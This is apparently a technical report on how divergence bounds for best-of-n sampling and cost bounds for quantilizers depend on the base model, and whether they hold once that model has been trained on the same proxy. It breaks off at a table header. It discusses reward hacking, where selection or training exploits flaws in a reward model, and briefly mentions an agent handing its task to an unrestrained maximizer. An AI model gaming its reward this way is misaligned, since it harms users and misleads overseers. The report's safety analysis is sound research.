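# How best-of-n divergence bounds and quantilizer cost bounds depend on the base distribution

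## Proxies, samplers and the distance between distributions

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Best-of-n draws n answers, scores them automatically and returns the one with the highest score. A quantilizer is a more cautious method that ranks the possible answers by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, say the top tenth, in proportion to each answer's original probability.

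Best-of-n and quantilizers interest AI safety researchers because the scorer is an imperfect proxy for what people want, and searching hard for high scores tends to find answers that score well because of its flaws. Both methods limit the search. One theorem bounds how far best-of-n can shift the distribution of outputs, and another bounds how much a quantilizer can increase expected harm. Both bounds are relative to the model that supplies the answers, so how reassuring they are depends on what developers had already done to that model.

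### Why the top-scoring answer may be a bad one

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The model drafts 64 answers, and a second model, the reward model, scores them. Developers often build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fitting that number to human judgements about which of two answers is better (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Most of the drafts are vague or correct, but one or two are confident and wrong. If the people who compared answers slightly overvalued confidence, the reward model will score confident answers too high, and a wrong draft may get the highest score.

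The reward model's score is a *proxy*, a stand-in for what developers really want that they use to select outputs or train models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and programmatic verifiers as the usual sources of proxies, so a suite of software tests is also a proxy. A *cost* is a harm that the proxy does not measure, here the harm to a user who follows the wrong advice. Costs are never negative, so a good answer to one user cannot cancel the harm to another.

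Picking the highest-scoring answer makes the problem worse than the scorer's average quality would suggest. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and when there are many candidates, error is likely to have raised the winner's score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, the economists' term for auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Drawing more answers also brings in rarer ones. In the worst case that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs for best-of-n, the scorer's errors are on answers that the model seldom writes, and a large n makes those answers more likely to be drawn.

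In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 64 candidates, about half of the answers that best-of-n returns come from the top 1 percent of the model's output, as ranked by the scorer. A scoring fault confined to that top 1 percent would barely change the average accuracy developers use to grade reward models, but it would affect about half of what users see.

As n grows, best-of-n with an imperfect proxy usually raises the average true value at first and then lowers it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small example with five possible outputs, which have probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent and true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The proxy ranks the first three correctly but gives its two highest scores to the two rarest outputs, which are poor. A single random draw has an average true value of 0.31.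 With eight draws the average rises to 0.68, because the third output is both good and fairly common. With more draws, best-of-n selects the rare outputs more often. With a thousand, the rarest output is almost certain to be among the candidates, the proxy ranks it first, and the average true value drops to about 0.10.

Wahi points out that an imperfect proxy isn't always harmful: if the scorer overrates every answer by the same amount, the ranking is still right and selection does no damage. Real failures may also be uncommon at small n. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and a range of reward models. They found few cases in which more draws made the selected answers worse, all of them in code generation, but warn that results from 32 answers guarantee nothing about larger budgets. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem,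 they had one reward model score the answers without seeing the questions. Correctness peaked at four draws and was about six percentage points lower at 256.

### Two ways to measure a shift

The *sampler* is the model that writes the candidates, and the *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which it writes them. Selection produces a new distribution in which high-scoring answers are more common. The *reference distribution* is the starting point for measuring how far the new distribution has moved. For best-of-n, people normally use the base distribution as the reference, but Lambert (2026) notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one can measure the divergence from any other model just as well.

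The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all outputs x. For each output one takes the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed, and then averages those logarithms over samples from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The *maximum density ratio* is simpler: it is the largest factor by which any single output has become more probable.

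Both are easy to compute for the question about medicines if its answers fall into three groups. The base and reweighted probabilities below are invented for this example.

| Answer | Base probability | After reweighting | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Correct | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.02 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 2.01 |

Before the reweighting, the distribution equals its reference, so the KL divergence is 0 and the maximum density ratio is 1. Afterwards, the three terms of the KL divergence are −0.173, 0.134 and 0.302, which add up to 0.26 nats. The maximum density ratio is 7.5, reached on the confident and wrong answers.

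Now suppose a wrong answer has a cost of 1 and the others have none. The expected cost rises from 0.02 to 0.15, a factor of 7.5, which equals the maximum density ratio. Each output contributes its probability times its cost, so if no probability has grown more than 7.5-fold and no cost is negative, the expected cost can't have grown more than 7.5-fold. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) shows that the maximum density ratio is exactly the largest factor by which the expectation of any non-negative quantity can grow. One can therefore use the ratio without knowing what the cost is or which outputs carry it, which is useful when nobody has managed to score the harm.

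KL divergence is less informative about rare harms because it measures the size of a shift but not its direction. A different reweighting of the same base, to 0.16 vague, 0.82 correct and 0.02 confident and wrong, also has a KL divergence of 0.26 nats, but its maximum density ratio is only 1.71 and the expected cost is unchanged. Two shifts of practically the same size in nats can therefore leave the expected harm to users unchanged or multiply it by more than seven. Wahi gives a more extreme pair, with a base of three equally likely outputs, one of them overrated. A shift of 0.280 nats can make the overrated output rarer, while a shift of only 0.013 nats can make it more common.

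The KL divergence does limit how much the expected cost can rise when the cost has a known maximum. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Wahi applies to the errors of a proxy, the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For 0.26 nats that is 0.36, so the expected cost in the example could be as high as 0.38, nineteen times its starting value. The true figure after the reweighting in the table was 0.15. The bound is valid but loose, and it is loosest in relative terms when the harm was rare at the start.

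The KL divergence is never more than the logarithm of the maximum density ratio (0.26 against 2.01 in the table), because it is an average of log ratios and an average cannot exceed the largest value. *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) places both measures in one family, the Rényi divergences, which never decrease as a parameter called the order increases. KL divergence has order one, and the logarithm of the maximum density ratio has order infinity. A limit on the ratio therefore also limits the KL divergence, but a limit on the KL divergence does not limit the ratio, because an output can become enormously more likely and still be too rare to add much to the KL divergence.

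KL divergence, often called "KL distance", is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two distributions changes its value, in the table from 0.26 to 0.20 nats. Throughout this report, the new distribution comes first and the reference second. The KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference. Selection cannot make the divergence from its own base infinite, because every answer it returns came from the sampler.

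### Where a proxy's scores enter a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. It can then continue text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers next fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and it learns to reply in that manner. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made this sequence standard. By Lambert's account, it used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

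In that sequence, the proxy's scores are first used in the reinforcement learning stage, because pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations finish before the reward model exists. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm usually subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from a reference model. According to Liu and colleagues, the reference is typically the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, though Lambert adds that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. In that case, the penalty measures distance from a model that may already have been trained on many of the same scores.

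Recent training recipes are harder to interpret because scores can also enter through the training data. In rejection sampling, a common technique, a model writes many responses and is then fine-tuned on those that a reward model ranks highest. The training step looks just like fine-tuning on demonstrations, but the demonstrations were selected using the proxy. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 went through several such loops. According to Lambert, DeepSeek drew the first fine-tuning examples from an earlier model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, ran large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, used rejection sampling on the result to build a set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on those, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

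OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that spread by this route. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it later audited, the reward for that personality tended to favour responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over responses to the same problem without them. The rewards applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without it. OpenAI then found many examples with the same words in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT‑5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality but still showed an increase. This habit was harmless, but harmful errors could spread the same way, and the name of a training stage doesn't prove that no proxy influenced it.

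A sampler is *untrained* with respect to a proxy if nobody has ever updated it using that proxy's scores, either directly through reinforcement learning or indirectly through data that the scores helped to select or produce. A pretrained model is untrained in this sense, and so is one with extensive fine-tuning on demonstrations that people wrote themselves. A model can be untrained with respect to a test suite and heavily trained with respect to a reward model. Applying the definition still takes judgement when two proxies are related. Two reward models fitted to the same human comparisons will probably share some errors, so a sampler trained on the first model's scores may already lean towards the second's mistakes, even though it counts as untrained with respect to the second.

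The KL divergence of the best-of-n output distribution from the base distribution is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines this formula in detail. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution.

Neither sentence restricts how the base distribution was produced. Suppose the reweighting in the table came from reinforcement learning against the reward model, and a developer now runs a quantilizer with q = 1/2 on the resulting model, using the same reward model to rank the answers. The guarantee still holds, so the expected cost at most doubles. But the trained model's expected cost is already 0.15, so the bound is 0.30, which is fifteen times the expected cost of the model before it was trained on the proxy. What do the two guarantees still limit once the sampler has been trained on the same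 proxy used to select its answers?

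## Best-of-n from a fixed sampler: the divergence formula and what it assumes

The best-of-n bound comes from a short calculation about ranks. The calculation shows why the bound holds after any amount of earlier training on the proxy, and how much a developer can conclude from the bound about harm.

### From ranks to nats

Take one prompt and a sampler that does not change while it generates the candidates. An answer's rank is the share of the sampler's output that scores lower, so an answer at rank 0.9 scores higher than 90 percent of the output. Suppose for now that no two answers tie and that every individual answer is very unlikely. The rank of a single random answer is then, by definition, uniform between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.9 with probability 0.9.

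Best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest rank. That rank is below u exactly when all n candidates rank below u, and since the draws are independent, this happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the selected candidate's rank is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1 at every rank, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer at rank u. With four draws, an answer at rank 1 becomes four times as likely, one at rank 0.5 half as likely, and one at rank 0.1 only 1/250 as likely.

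The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du

= log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

= log n − (n−1)/n.

The remaining integral in the second line is the average of log u over the winners, which equals −1/n by integration by parts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gets the same integral by comparing the largest of n exponential random variables with a single one.

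A rule that returned only answers from the top 1/n of the sampler's output would make each of them n times as likely, which gives a divergence of exactly log n nats. Best-of-n diverges a little less because some winners come from below the top 1/n (about 36 percent of them with 16 draws). The subtracted term accounts for this difference and approaches one nat as n grows.

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average rank of the winner |
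|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.999 |

The winner's average rank, n/(n+1), is also the chance that it outscores one fresh draw from the same sampler. The divergence grows slowly with n, so doubling its value at 1,024 draws would take nearly 390,000 draws.

The result does not depend on the sampler or the proxy, because the calculation replaces answers with their ranks, which are uniform for every sampler and scorer. The divergence of best-of-4 from its base model is therefore 0.64 nats, whether that model has just been fine-tuned on demonstrations or has also had long reinforcement learning against the reward model that now selects the answer.

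The harm can be very different in the two cases, even though the divergence is 0.64 nats in both. In the example of the two medicines, training on the proxy raised the share of confident wrong answers from 2 to 15 percent. Suppose the reward model always ranks those answers first, so that best-of-4 returns one whenever one is among the candidates. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent, with the original model and 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent, with the trained model.

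### Why the formula is only an upper bound

A language model's possible answers are discrete and some are quite likely, so the same answer can appear several times among the candidates. Several papers nevertheless treated the formula as the exact divergence. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues disproved this equality and showed that the formula is an upper bound for every n and every prompt.

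To see why, we can cut the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, ordered from lowest score to highest. Each segment's length is its output's probability, so sampling an output is the same as picking a uniformly random point and taking the segment it lands in. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost, so an output whose segment runs from a to b wins with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The formula gives the KL divergence of the rightmost point's distribution from the uniform distribution, but the output depends only on which segment the point is in. By the data-processing inequality, grouping points into segments can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the output distributions is at most the formula's value.

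Beirami and colleagues assume a finite set of outputs with distinct scores. Mroueh removes both assumptions. The proof requires only that selection preserve the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores, which it does when the selector breaks ties at random. The upper bound therefore also holds for a proxy such as a pass/fail test suite, although the true divergence may be far lower with so many ties.

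Beirami and colleagues' smallest example has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With four draws, the exact divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With 64 draws, the output is almost certainly the better one, and the divergence is very close to log 2, or 0.69 nats. That is the maximum, because no output can become more than twice as likely as it was. The formula gives 3.17 nats for 64 draws and keeps growing as n increases.

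The gap is usually small for long answers. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. This bound grows roughly as n²δ because it counts pairs of draws, so the formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If δ is one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005 nats for 16 draws and about 0.008 nats for 64. For 1,024 draws the bound is 2.1 nats, so the formula could substantially overstate the divergence.

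When the top-scoring output is already likely, the gap between the formula and the true divergence grows without limit as n increases. If that output has base probability ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε) once n is large enough that best-of-n almost always returns it. The formula then exceeds the true divergence by roughly log(nε) − 1. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google, using the model's own log-probability as the score. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", where one answer dominates, the formula was loose even at about 20 draws.

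Beirami and colleagues also propose a practical estimate that needs only n and the probability the sampler gave the returned answer. A rougher version is log((1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε), where ε is now that probability. For 64 draws and a returned answer that had probability one half, this is 0.69 nats, as in the two-output example. For a returned answer with probability one in a billion, it is 4.16 nats, almost one nat above the formula, and the full estimate corrects for that difference. They conjecture that the full estimate is on average an upper bound on the true divergence. Their numerical tests support this, but they did not prove it.

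The exact divergence depends on the sampler, but it is a poor test of whether the sampler was trained on the proxy, because such training can make the divergence smaller. If training has already raised the probability of the top-scoring output to 0.9, best-of-n can add at most log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, however many candidates it draws. A small exact divergence can therefore mean that selection had little effect because the sampler had already learned to produce outputs that score highly on the proxy.

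### How much likelier a rare harm can become

The limit on harm comes from a simpler argument. Best-of-n can return a given output only if at least one of the n draws produced it. If the output has base probability p, the chance of that is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most n·p. The maximum density ratio is therefore at most n, and the expected cost can grow by no more than that factor:

expected cost of best-of-n ≤ n × expected cost of the base distribution.

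This bound does not require the assumptions about ties or improbable answers. It holds for every rule that returns one of n independent draws, even if the rule does not pick the highest score. One such rule, *soft best-of-n*, picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that as n grows, the output of soft best-of-n approaches the exponential tilt, the distribution that achieves the highest average score for a given KL divergence. For any given n, soft best-of-n still increases cost by at most a factor of n, however closely it approximates the tilt.

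Mroueh gets a consistent result using Rényi divergences. The bound on the divergence of order α is log( n^α / (α(n−1)+1) ) / (α−1). As α goes to infinity, this bound tends to log n, the logarithm of a density ratio of n.

When a harm is rare, best-of-n can come very close to the bound of n times the base probability. If the proxy scores a harmful output above everything else and its base probability is one in a million, best-of-16 returns it with a probability just under 16 in a million. The bound is looser for more common harms. If confident wrong answers have a base probability of 2 percent, the bound for 16 draws is 32 percent and the worst case is 28 percent. For 64 draws, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so gives no information, while the worst case is 73 percent.

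A developer who knew only the KL divergence, and not that it came from best-of-n, could promise much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard inequality that leads to a bound. For any function f of the output,

average of f under the new distribution ≤ KL + log( average of exp(f) under the reference ).

Take a bad event with reference probability p, and let f equal log(1/p) when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The average of exp(f) under the reference is then p·(1/p) + (1−p), which is less than 2. The left-hand side is the new probability of the event times log(1/p). Dividing gives

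new probability of the event ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p).

The table applies this to an event with a base probability of one in a million and compares the result with the n-fold bound.

| Draws (n) | Bound from the KL divergence alone | Bound from the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.000004 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.000016 |
| 64 | 0.28 | 0.000064 |
| 1,024 | 0.48 | 0.001 |

At 16 draws, the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Pinsker's inequality, which limited the change in the earlier example, is even weaker for such a rare event and allows its probability to change by up to 0.96.

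Some distributions come close to the bound from the KL divergence. Suppose the reference does the harmful thing once in a million times, and a model does it 16.5 percent of the time but otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. The KL divergence is then 1.83 nats, slightly less than the 1.84 nats the formula gives for best-of-16. Best-of-16 is safe against rare harms because it has only 16 chances to draw them, so it can't produce such a distribution, but training might. A developer who sees 1.8 nats for a reinforcement learning run and concludes that it is no worse than best-of-16 is therefore making a mistake that could matter a great deal.

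Even within best-of-n, the KL divergence can barely reflect how much more likely a rare output has become. Beirami and colleagues plot an example with five outputs, where the highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000 and the others share the rest equally. With 100 draws, the rare output becomes almost 100 times as likely, but the second-best output still wins almost every time. The exact divergence is 1.41 nats, hardly more than the log 4 it would be if the rare output did not exist. The divergence rises clearly above log 4 only when n is large enough for the rare output to win a substantial share of the time.

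### How the KL divergence became the measure of optimization

Despite these weaknesses, researchers measure optimization in nats, a habit that goes back to work on summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, optimized against it to varying degrees, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

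Stiennon and colleagues plotted quality against the amount of optimization. For reinforcement learning, they measured optimization by the KL divergence from the supervised model, which they were already penalizing during training. For best-of-n, they gave the divergence formula in a footnote and suggested that the divergence from the supervised baseline could serve as a distance. However, when they compared policies with the same average reward, people rated best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally, even though the reinforcement learning policies were farther from the baseline in KL divergence. One of their published samples comes from a policy at a divergence of 250, whereas their largest best-of-n experiment, with 2,048 draws, reached at most 6.6 nats.

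Hilton and Gao stated the interpretation explicitly in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), writing that the KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". They noted that the formula for best-of-n requires a distribution without point masses, so no single outcome can have positive probability. They also warned that "not all nats are equal". In their experience, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats, but at small divergences it gained more per nat than reinforcement learning did.

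Later that year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned the measure into quantitative laws. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score the gold score. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with constants α and β that depend on the proxy and the method, the gold score followed

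best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d).

Under both laws, the gold score rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. It returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the best-of-n law, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the scores when they tested it at up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). They calculated the best-of-n divergences from the formula instead of measuring them, so strictly speaking their plotted values are upper bounds.

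Results improved smoothly as proxies grew larger or were trained on more data. The same reinforcement learning law later turned out to fit methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that for these methods the law had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic curve in d did about as well.

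Gao and colleagues measured divergence from a model that had been trained only on human-written demonstrations after pretraining, so the divergence reflected all of the optimization against the proxy. If an experiment started from a model already trained on the proxy, its plot would still start at zero divergence, but part of the rise and fall might already have happened.

Gao and colleagues also gave reasons not to use KL divergence to compare optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement or deterioration. A shift in phrasing can increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually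 reached a higher peak.

The choice of reference matters when a developer trains in several rounds, fitting a new reward model to fresh human comparisons each time. Because the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, Gao and colleagues assume that d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds. Under this assumption, four rounds of 1 nat each, measured from the model at the start of each round, would end 16 nats from the original model, whereas adding the four divergences would give only 4. They did not test this simplifying assumption, and divergence accumulates differently under repeated best-of-n selection.

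### The condition on the scores

The square root in these laws has a theoretical explanation, with a condition attached. Mroueh proves that if the score is sub-Gaussian under the reference distribution with variance parameter σ², then for any other distribution

| average score under the new distribution − average score under the reference | ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

A sub-Gaussian score has thin tails, meaning that extreme values are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution. For best-of-n, the divergence formula goes on the right-hand side of the bound. With 16 draws and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the average score can rise by at most 1.92, and it actually rises by 1.77. Pinsker's inequality is the special case in which the quantity of interest always lies between 0 and 1.

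If the scores don't have thin tails, a tiny divergence can raise the average score a lot. Suppose a faulty reward model gives one output in a million a score of 10,000 and all others scores near zero. Raising that output's probability to one in a thousand uses about 0.006 nats and raises the average score by about 10. Mroueh points out that reward models usually produce an unbounded number, so a developer can't assume that the scores have a maximum. Mroueh and Nitsure, in the later conference version of the work, keep the thin-tail condition on the reference distribution's scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more real value than the base model, and a KL penalty does not prevent this.

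Mroueh and Nitsure's bound limits how much a score can change, so it mainly explains why improvement slows down. It applies to the true reward only if the true reward also has thin tails under the reference. Rare, very costly failures would make the lower tail thick, so the n-fold bound is more useful for them.

The thin-tail condition applies to rewards under the reference distribution, and training can change whether a model meets it. Mroueh suggests using a reference whose rewards have somewhat heavier tails to raise the ceiling on improvement. Each sampler therefore needs its own check, because a result for the original model may not hold after reinforcement learning has changed it.

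Aouad and colleagues bring the amount of human data into the same picture. They call the permitted KL divergence K a limit on optimization pressure and ask how large it should be when the proxy comes from M comparisons. In their model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and each possible response is relevant to a given prompt with probability a. The gain in true reward is then at most

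σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2aM) ) ).

Beyond a certain point, increasing K stops helping because the comparisons hold no more information about which responses are good. The sensible budget for K grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many support about 2.3 more nats. To test this, Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed Qwen model and had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs. Their law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their measurements for both best-of-n and the exponential tilt.

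The proof requires the base policy to be what Aouad and colleagues call reward-blind. Its choice may depend on which responses are relevant to a prompt, but among those responses it must be independent of the true rewards. The theorem does not apply to a base policy that has already learned from the comparisons, because a divergence measured from that policy leaves out the optimization that produced it. If K is zero, for example, the policy does not change and the formula allows no improvement over a blind choice, even though the policy is already better than that.

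## A quantilizer over human demonstrations: the 1/q cost guarantee

Best-of-n has an n-fold limit on harm as a by-product of drawing only n answers, whereas Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to have such a limit. She proposed it in 2015, while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in a paper for a workshop at the 2016 AAAI conference. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, illustrates the problem with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's remedy is to choose at random among the better actions that a person might plausibly have taken. The base distribution could then be human actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one.

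### The rule and its proof

A q-quantilizer lists the options from the highest proxy score to the lowest and goes down the list until their combined base probability reaches q. It then picks one of the options it has passed, in proportion to their base probabilities. If D(a) is the base probability of option a and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) = D(a)/q for options above the cutoff,

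Q(a) = whatever probability remains, for the option at the cutoff,

Q(a) = 0 for options below it.

If several options tie at the cutoff, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities, as in the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

Suppose the reward model in the example of the two medicines ranks the confident wrong answers first and the correct ones second, with ties inside each group. The top tenth of the base distribution then consists of all the wrong answers (0.02) and part of the correct ones (0.08), so a 0.1-quantilizer gives a wrong answer 20 percent of the time and a correct one 80 percent of the time. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer of the proxy, which here would always give a wrong answer.

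The fraction q is a share of base probability, not of the number of options. Short summaries often omit this. For example, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the top q proportion of actions. If a million absurd plans rank highest but have a combined base probability of one in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most one in ten million.

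The cost guarantee takes three lines:

1. Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option a.
2. Costs are never negative, so Q(a)·c(a) ≤ D(a)·c(a)/q.
3. Adding up over all options, Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

Only the option at the cutoff needs a check in the first line. That option and those ranked above it have a total base probability of at least q, so the remaining probability it receives is at most D(a)/q.

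The same result follows without algebra. A sample from the base distribution falls in the top fraction with probability q, and when it does, it has the same distribution as the quantilizer's output. The base distribution's expected cost is therefore at least q times the quantilizer's. The worst case occurs when all the harm lies in the top fraction.

If no option straddles the cutoff, the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is exactly log(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. An option that straddles the cutoff makes the divergence smaller. In the medicine example, it is 0.87 nats, while log(1/q) is 2.30.

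A developer can't usually list every answer a language model might give, but can draw 1,000 answers, keep the ten with the highest scores and return one of them at random. The same guarantee holds for this approximation. Each draw has at most a one in ten chance of being the answer returned, and there are 1,000 draws, so the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. Best-of-n is the special case that keeps only one answer.

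The cap also addresses a problem with *satisficing*, an older idea in which an agent accepts any action that is good enough. One such action is to build a second system that maximizes the proxy without restraint. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. If people would do it once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000. The argument is weaker if the base distribution comes from people who routinely hand their work to AI systems.

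### Why no other rule does better

Suppose a developer knows only that the cost is never negative, and wants a rule whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible cost function. The rule then cannot make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If it did, and only that option had a cost, the expected cost would grow by more than a factor of 1/q.

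If each option a can have probability at most D(a)/q, a rule gets the highest average proxy score by giving the highest-scoring option its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This rule is the quantilizer, and no other rule with the same worst-case limit on cost has a higher average proxy score.

Best-of-n therefore achieves a slightly lower average rank than a quantilizer with the same limit on cost. Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with q = 1/16 both have a 16-fold limit, but their average ranks are 0.941 and 0.969. A quantilizer with q = 2/17 matches best-of-16's average rank of 0.941 and lowers the limit to 8.5-fold.

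The optimality result holds for a developer with no information about which actions have high cost. A developer who knew that the proxy's errors were all in the top 0.1 percent of the base distribution would do better to exclude that part and sample from just below it.

The quantilizer can also be derived from a penalty. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an agent that maximizes its average score minus a multiple of its Rényi divergence from a base distribution. If the divergence is the KL divergence, the best policy is the exponential tilt, which weights each option's base probability by the exponential of its score divided by the penalty strength. If the divergence is the logarithm of the maximum density ratio, the best policy is a quantilizer whose q depends on the penalty strength, the scores and the base distribution.

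The two penalties treat rare answers differently. Suppose nearly all answers score 0 and one in a million scores 20. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the exponential tilt returns the high-scoring answer 99.8 percent of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer returns it once in 10,000 tries, and raising its score to a billion would not change that rate.

Penalizing the maximum density ratio itself, without the logarithm, gives the penalty a direct meaning. If the expected cost under the base distribution is at most k, and the cost is on the same scale as the proxy score, then the true value that a policy can guarantee is

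average proxy score − k × maximum density ratio.

The bound on expected cost increases by k for each unit of density ratio. For a quantilizer the ratio is 1/q, so the bound is k/q. The best q therefore depends on k, which can't be determined from the proxy or the selection rule.

### The premise about the demonstrations

The role of k is clearest in Carey's (2019) *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, which divides what a designer wants into an explicit reward, which is the proxy, and an implicit reward, which is everything the proxy leaves out. Human demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their average implicit reward is at least −k. When the implicit reward is never positive, it is the cost with a minus sign, so k-adequacy means that the demonstrations have an expected cost of at most k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the stated goal but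 must then demonstrate it properly.

Suppose each harmful answer costs 1 and all others cost 0, so that expected cost is the probability of harm. If the demonstrations have an expected cost of 0.001, a 0.01-quantilizer will give a harmful answer at most 10 percent of the time. If their expected cost is 0.05, the limit is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. In that case 5 percent of the base distribution is harmful, so the answers in the top 1 percent could all be harmful. For harm measured this way, the guarantee is informative only if the base rate is below q.

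The sensible choice of q depends strongly on k. For example, suppose proxy scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quantilizer's average proxy score is then 1 − q/2, and its true value is guaranteed to be at least 1 − q/2 − k/q. This lower bound is highest when q is √(2k), or when q is 1 if √(2k) is greater than 1.

| Base cost k | Best q | Guaranteed value at best q | Imitation (q = 1) | With q = 0.01 |
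|---|---|---|---|---|
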